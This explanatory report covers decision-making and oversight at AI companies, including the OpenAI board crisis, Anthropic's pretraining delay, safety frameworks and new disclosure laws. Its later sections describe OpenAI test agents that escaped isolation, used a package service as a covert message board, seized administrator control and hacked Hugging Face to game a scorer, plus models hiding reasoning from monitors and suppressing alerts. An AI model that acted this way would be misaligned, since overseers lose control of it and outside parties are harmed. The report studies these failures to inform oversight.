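Individuals' share of past credit would also be a poor guide to preventing the next disaster. Suppose ten officers share the shifts at a warning desk equally, and each wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten. Replacing one of them with somebody who never makes a mistake lowers the average error rate from 10 per cent to 9. Training that halves everyone's error rate lowers it to 5 per cent. A second, independent sensor that exposes nine false alarms in ten would cut the risk of acting on a false alarm by 90 per cent on every shift, provided that the officers' superiors waited for its data.

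## Which decisions at AI companies have rested on a few people?

The officers on the submarine B-59 had moments to correct their captain, while decisions at AI companies usually unfold over days or weeks, which gives other people time to reverse them. In November 2023, four directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, and the staff and the largest investor forced them to take him back within five days. Smaller decisions have often rested on even fewer people. In one case, a single employee rewrote a chatbot's instructions in the middle of the night.

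### Four votes against Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI. Its directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

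On 17 November four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, who lost his seat on the board and resigned from the company the same day.

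The decision needed at least four votes and got exactly four, so each one was pivotal. Sutskever's vote was the least predictable, because he worked for Altman and had helped to found the company. In October 2025 he testified in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, which made that possible.

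Sutskever had also written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. The case against Altman therefore depended heavily on two executives as well as on the four votes.

There is little evidence that the board dismissed Altman to slow down dangerous research, though many people believed it did. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded that trust had broken down and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of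 development. It also found that they were entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it.

### Five days later

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. On 20 November more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed their letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November the two sides agreed on Altman's return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat.

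The directors still had every legal power they had used on the 17th. They could have refused to resign and kept control of a company with hardly any staff. Sutskever confirmed in his testimony that Toner had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But the staff would then have carried on the same research at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority.

A more experienced board might have done better. WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or any warning to the people most affected. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and he testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. A board that had published its evidence and found a respected successor in advance might have kept more of the staff, but it would still have faced Microsoft's offer and the share sale,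 so it would probably have had to compromise too.

### An update that felt "slightly off"

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, praise their bad ideas, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI restored the earlier version a few days later and, on 2 May, published an unusually frank account of its mistake.

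The update combined several changes, one of which trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Each change had looked useful separately, but OpenAI suspected that together they had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. This fits Charles Perrow's view that complex systems fail through combinations that nobody planned.

Before its release, the new version did well on the standard tests, and a small trial group of users liked it. Some expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model and judge its behaviour, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery that could have backed them up. It released the version on the strength of the test results and the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

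OpenAI did not name the people who made that choice. In its account, it treats the question as open, so the rules apparently allowed somebody to hold the update back. Commercial pressure may have acted mainly through the test results, since a test of what users like will favour a model that flatters them. Another manager with the same results would probably have released the update too, because overruling good results because of a feeling is hard to defend to colleagues.

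OpenAI had a much easier decision than Stanislav Petrov, because the company would have lost only a few weeks by delaying needlessly. Its testers' role was closer to that of the sailors who can stop a landing on an aircraft carrier, but the testers could only give an opinion.

The company then moved closer to the carrier's rule. It said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems such as deception or an unreliable personality could block a release even if the metrics looked good. It also added tests for flattery. The next person to make such a decision will have more support for refusing a launch, but the testers still have no veto.

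### One person and Grok's instructions

Chatbots follow a system prompt, written instructions that the company gives the model before a user types anything. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or television.

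xAI said that the change was unauthorised, broke its internal policies and had bypassed its normal review. It did not say who was responsible. Musk had often posted about the same subject, which led to speculation, but nobody has produced evidence of who made the change or on whose wishes.

The rules clearly forbade what this person did, but nothing in the software enforced them, just as no lock enforced the rules for the torpedo on B-59. A different person on duty that night would probably have left the prompt alone. But in February, an xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone. Two such changes in about three months point to a weakness in the access employees had, as well as in the people who misused it.

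After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, added checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. These measures make it harder for one person to act alone, but they do less to stop bad instructions that go through the normal process. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code behind the bot, which had been live for 16 hours. It did not describe the update as unauthorised. The instructions it listed included one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

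### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest recent case of a company choosing to wait. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards rules that he wants the government to impose on every company.

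Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving models' capabilities to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could be extended if the company is unhappy with its progress by January.

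Amodei wrote that "we" had decided, so he may not have been the only person whose agreement mattered. Competition was a reason not to wait. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public. But Karpf (2026) pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race, and a company in the lead can wait more easily.

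A different chief executive, if promoted from inside Anthropic, might well have done the same, since some of its senior leaders had publicly called for a slower pace that summer. An outsider hired to please shareholders probably would not have volunteered it. The company's record doesn't settle what another chief executive would have done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances.

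Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause, but neither offered evidence. Amodei says Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would put them in a better position than bloggers to find out.

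Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so Anthropic lost an early lead without keeping a powerful chatbot from the public.

### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the new delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thought this figure was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

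The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer simulation of AI research that predicts when AI will reach milestones such as writing all of a company's code or far surpassing the best humans at almost every mental task. In the simulation, a model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and how efficiently the software uses that power. As models improve, they take over more of the research, which speeds up the next improvement. The median is the middle value of the simulated delays.

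The result is small because only the pretraining run stops. Anthropic's researchers keep running experiments and finding better methods, with help from their existing models. When the run starts in January, it can use everything they learned in the meantime, so the resulting model may be better than the one they would have started training in November. The main loss is six more weeks of work without the new model's help. If that model would have made research 6 per cent faster, working without it for 42 days would lose about two and a half days of progress. This is a rough illustration, much simpler than the group's own calculation.

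In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assessed a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree to limit how well their pretrained models may predict text. They described a general problem with holding back discoveries. A company that keeps making discoveries but stops using them builds up an "overhang" and can catch up quickly once the limit ends. A thief or rival who obtains the unused methods can also move ahead. They still favoured a limit, because even a temporary slowdown gives some extra time, and under a lasting one the overhang might never be used.

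Anthropic's second promise may matter more. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making AI more capable. Lifland's group estimated that keeping this promise while AI was taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The delays accumulate because each new model brings another wait.

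Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same simulation to study superintelligence and found that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Research slows only a little, because the best model already in use is not far behind the new one. Amodei had written in his September essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

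These figures are not very secure, because they all come from one model and depend on how much AI already speeds up research. The group has changed its mind about that speedup before. The December 2025 version of its model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version had. Then the evaluator METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If new models now contribute much more to research than they do in the simulation, six weeks without one would cause a delay of more than three days.

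The estimate also measures only time. Anthropic said it wanted to make its weights harder to steal and its model better aligned. Success at either could matter far more than a three-day postponement, but that depends on how Anthropic uses the weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point to Fortune (2026) about an earlier round of temporary slowdowns at Anthropic. He said companies needed to spend the extra time on serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. He also wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify across the whole industry, not "ad hoc decisions".

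### What resignations have changed

Employees below the top have less authority, but they can resign and say why. Of these resignations, Daniel Kokotajlo's from OpenAI in April 2024 probably had the clearest effect. He left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth.

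The news site Vox reported on these agreements in May 2024. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Within days the company released former employees from their promises and said it would not cancel their shares. One person's refusal helped change a rule for hundreds of others, though it took a journalist and leaked documents to make the company act.

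That same month Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that there was much more to do. OpenAI broke up the team and spread its work across other groups, then set up a board committee on safety. Leike went to Anthropic. His departure from OpenAI drew attention to the problem, but the company lost the person who had been complaining about it internally.

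Public letters from AI company employees have had mixed results. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. OpenAI answered that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported a California safety bill, but the governor vetoed it.

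A much larger letter followed in July 2026. More than 1,100 employees signed it, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter as asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Critics suspected the companies of wanting regulation that would protect them from competitors, and asked why they needed the government's help to stop work they could stop themselves. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might at some point need to pace AI development.

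Several things the signatories wanted happened in the following months. Anthropic temporarily slowed some of its work and mentioned the letter when it explained why. Amodei called for a general slowdown in September, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the staff. Amodei had signed the letter himself, along with several companies' chief scientists and founders, so it was not simply a case of staff pressing their leaders. He also had other reasons. The first concern he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which would have worried executives even without the letter.

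### Models that staff do not want to release

Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that by November 2026 many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some employees thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

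The sources described two main problems. The first was that training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. The second was that researchers had relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

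An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model for security reasons. If that was the delay Amodei announced six days later, the article cannot have caused it, but the same worries among staff may have.

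Mills's sources are anonymous, and people who tell a reporter about their fears may be more worried than their colleagues. But there are more than two dozen of them, which makes them hard to dismiss, and the companies did not deny in their replies that the models were difficult to control. The sources had less influence than you might expect from a group that size. In 2023 OpenAI's staff got their way within days because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once, they had somewhere to go, and the board could immediately grant what they wanted. Employees who disagree about whether a danger can be fixed will find it much harder to make a joint demand.

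### Why restraint is easier to undo

OpenAI and xAI could quickly reverse their own mistakes because they ran the models on their own computers. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with the older one in about a day. It didn't need anyone else's agreement, and no competitor had a reason to keep the flattering version available. A decision to hold back, however, also depends on people who didn't make it. OpenAI's own staff and a large investor reversed Altman's dismissal. Anthropic's caution over the first Claude mattered much less because of ChatGPT, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended that.

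Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous model, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If one company gets a chief executive who is certain to hold back, that chance rises only to 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. An agreement that raised every company's chance to 95 per cent would raise the chance that all five hold back to about 77 per cent, so one careful leader helps most by making the others more careful too.

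Amodei hopes for this effect, which he calls a "race to the top". He says other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when new recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. If he is right, the six-week delay could matter more for the example it set than for the time it added. But competitors would have to be persuaded to follow that example, and they can use the same six weeks to catch up.

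## How well do institutions constrain AI companies?

Governments can now make AI companies publish safety rules, report some accidents and defend their conduct in court. But hardly any institution can stop a company before it does something dangerous, and the company can usually rewrite the rules that come closest to stopping it. The best test of these constraints so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks, but Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

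### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Most frontier AI companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and each can amend its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, contained an unusually strong promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

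The promise had some effect. Later that month, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard for such models so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from users getting around its safeguards. That argument is reasonable, but a standard constrains a company only weakly if the company can narrow it a week before it applies.

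In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the framework and dropped the promise to pause. According to Firstpost, it attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that protection against the most capable hackers became an industry-wide recommendation, but that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

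Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have good safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds, and it expects to lack the necessary information in many cases. Neither promise would apply in a close race against at least one careless company, the situation many people fear most.

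Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such commitments were worthless at any company. Anthropic's competitors had already written similar flexibility into their own frameworks. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

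Nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic delayed training its next model anyway. The delay depended on who was running the company rather than on the promise.

### Who can stop a release?

At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release a model based on the company's risk assessments. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. These reviews can lead to restraint. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, though Anthropic can end that pause at any time.

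Boards have more formal power. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions, one of which was that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. OpenAI cannot quietly drop this rule, because it made the commitment to state officials. But it is hard to tell how much the rule matters. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 50 groups asked California to revisit the deal because they thought it did too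 little to protect the non-profit's mission.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares and can choose a majority of the company's directors. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to reject the proposed reviewers. It has less power over the safety framework, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees therefore had no veto when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

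The power to halt releases also does little about models that a company doesn't plan to release. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Ten weeks of warning signs

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already had, and a research model trained to be unusually persistent. To measure the models' full abilities, the testers switched off safeguards used in the public versions and relied on isolation instead. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own with software tools, ran in a sealed environment with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact other agents. An internal service supplied the software packages the agents needed.

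The agents found ways around this isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a safety research group. Many of the agents could not solve their tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. They sought Hugging Face's data because it might show how the scorer worked.

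The test itself was part of the cause of the incident. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and late that month an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the cyberattack test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

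On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and blocked the routes the agents had used. The leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand how significant the message board was, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's systems.

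Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another automated alert sounded because agents were attacking OpenAI's own computers. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They compared notes with Hugging Face on 20 July and realised the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests, told the public on 21 July, and had halted all training and use of the research model by 25 July.

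By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. Wijk and colleagues found that it faded from 12 July, by which time many of the agents' runs had ended and the stolen data had proved of little use for tricking the scorer. People following up an automated alert eventually uncovered what had happened, but nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was going on.

### Would stopping the test in June have been enough?

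Unlike Stanislav Petrov, whose alarm was false, the on-call staff on 27 June had a real alarm, and they treated it as something that could wait. OpenAI would have lost very little by stopping the test, so this looks like a clear mistake.

The on-call staff's decision in June may not have been pivotal. Eight days later, on much stronger evidence, OpenAI did take the service offline, but it restarted the tests within two days and left a gap that the agents quickly found. A stop in June could easily have ended the same way, unless it had led somebody senior to ask why supposedly isolated agents were writing to one another. OpenAI has not explained what the on-call staff knew or why they decided as they did. Wijk and colleagues could not answer these questions because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope of their investigation.

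The incident was not very close to a catastrophe. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and the agents were acting to get a better score rather than to do harm. It is more worrying as evidence that barriers can fail. OpenAI was deliberately testing for the ability to break into computers, and its isolation, network controls and response to alerts all failed against models that had this ability.

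OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after an alarm unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New automated monitors read the reasoning that models write during training and testing, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI is also deciding in advance who may stop a test and who must approve a restart, and it is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. It calculated that the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

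This is close to the aircraft carriers' rule for suspending flights, and it would probably have changed the decision of 27 June. But it depends on the monitors working. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

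### Did OpenAI get used to the danger?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because none has yet caused a disaster. Her example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in its rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. When engineers warned the night before the launch that cold weather could make the seals fail, managers expected them to prove that flying was unsafe.

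In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They describe four causes. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, and each release that goes well seems to prove that the next will be safe. Divisions within a company keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside oversight loses its independence. They compare this loss of independence to oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf, and AI companies similarly write and carry out most of the tests that are supposed to restrain them.

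The Hugging Face incident fits the point about divided organisations best. People at OpenAI had seen the agents' messages by late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand their importance. There is less evidence of normalisation. The on-call staff may have let the test run because earlier oddities had been harmless, but OpenAI has not said so. Ten weeks is also short compared with the years of seal damage before Challenger.

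Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the three well-documented disasters they chose (the third is Three Mile Island) can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Their sample leaves out organisations that drifted and corrected themselves. They also accept that resignations and rewritten safety policies could be signs of companies learning. To distinguish learning from drift, they suggest checking whether successive versions of a policy follow new safety evidence or events in the competition between companies.

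Anthropic's list of changes allows a rough version of this test. By the company's own account, the most important loosening, in February 2026, followed competition. It gave other reasons for some smaller ones. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the time between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent testing had crowded out thorough testing. In July 2026 it stopped sharing completely unredacted risk reports with all regular staff and set a minimum of 200 readers, which it said would protect sensitive information. Other changes made the policy stricter, for example by giving the trust a say over outside reviews and requiring the company to disclose when the public version of a report leaves something out. Overall, Anthropic weakened its promises about when to stop but strengthened most of its promises about scrutiny.

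This supports the paper's argument that competition weakens safety rules, but it is not a good example of normalisation, because Anthropic announced the main change and argued for it in public. The test also can't always distinguish learning from drift. If Anthropic is right that the danger depends on what its competitors do, a competitor's progress is itself safety evidence, and a revision made in response could count as either.

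### How far do the old lessons apply?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) start from similar research in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a measure of a model's accuracy). They argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but failed to act, and that AI companies are repeating old mistakes such as constant rushing, hostility to bad news and safety reviews with no power to veto.

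Like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, the Hugging Face incident illustrates how parts that each work can combine into a dangerous system. Giving agents a package service was a sensible alternative to giving them internet access. Training models to work together was also useful, but OpenAI thinks it taught them to look for improvised ways to cooperate, and the package service provided one.

Kroll and colleagues are less convincing when they deny that AI needs new safety concepts. They describe unexpected behaviour as an ordinary surprise in complex software, and they reject questions about risk from AI as a disaster in itself. But OpenAI's agents discovered previously unknown flaws and got around a repair within days, whereas NORAD's faulty chip of 1980 did not adapt to engineers' attempts to fix it. Computer security specialists are used to opponents who adapt, but most research on reactors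 and shuttles assumes that the machine will not act as an opponent.

The paper's practical advice is more convincing. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation and audits can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", and they look for practices that force a decision. Their main example is the "error budget" used by engineers who keep large websites running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime to allow. If a service has to work 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, the company has to wait to launch new features. Executives can overrule this, but doing so has consequences, including a written review of what went wrong.

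OpenAI's 30-minute rule works similarly, because the company set it before anyone was under pressure to keep a test going. But error budgets succeed partly because outages cost companies money. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think outsiders have to impose the rule.

### What could an auditor have found?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check companies' safety claims using confidential information, as financial auditors do with accounts. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best. The paper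 recommends that the leading companies reach the second level soon, but says that nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two.

The METR and Redwood investigation shows that outside scrutiny is useful but limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI's account stressed the agents' search for answers. But OpenAI agreed the scope with the investigators and could remove almost any confidential information from their report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise. According to The Decoder, METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

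An audit in June 2026 would probably not have found software flaws that the software's maker did not know about. An auditor who could read the incident log and interview the on-call staff might have done more good by asking why the test was still running, but would have had to be there at the right time. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and want continuous monitoring, with findings that lapse when the facts behind them change.

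They also worry that audits could turn into box-ticking, especially if companies choose and pay their own auditors, and they propose a public body to supervise the auditors. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or insure AI risks, so they have a stake in the idea. Anthropic has adopted part of the idea. Its outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their criticisms. But the yearly check on whether Anthropic follows its own policy covers procedures, not results, and Kroll and colleagues distrust that kind of audit.

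### What the law requires

Three laws now require frontier AI companies to disclose safety information or soon will.

| Law | What companies must disclose | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Their safety framework; a report on each new frontier model; confidential summaries of the risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
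| New York, from January 2027 | Their safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against these companies since 2 August 2026 | Technical documents for regulators; a public summary of training data | "Without undue delay" | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California law also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. The developer may rewrite that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The requirement to follow the framework could encourage companies to promise less, because they can now be fined for breaking a promise they did not have to make. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

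It is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this law. All but one of the kinds of incident it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The New York law was not yet in force.

Neither state can block a release under its law, but the European Commission can. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers. The attack on Hugging Face ended less than three weeks earlier. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, because both had disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally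 investigate both companies, possibly starting that month.

Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU law. Their argument applies better to OpenAI's research model than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If they are right, the Commission can regulate what companies sell but not the experiments in which the July agents escaped.

### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November under existing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He accused the company of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

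The investigation has already produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public about only 27 of them. No court has yet tested this claim.

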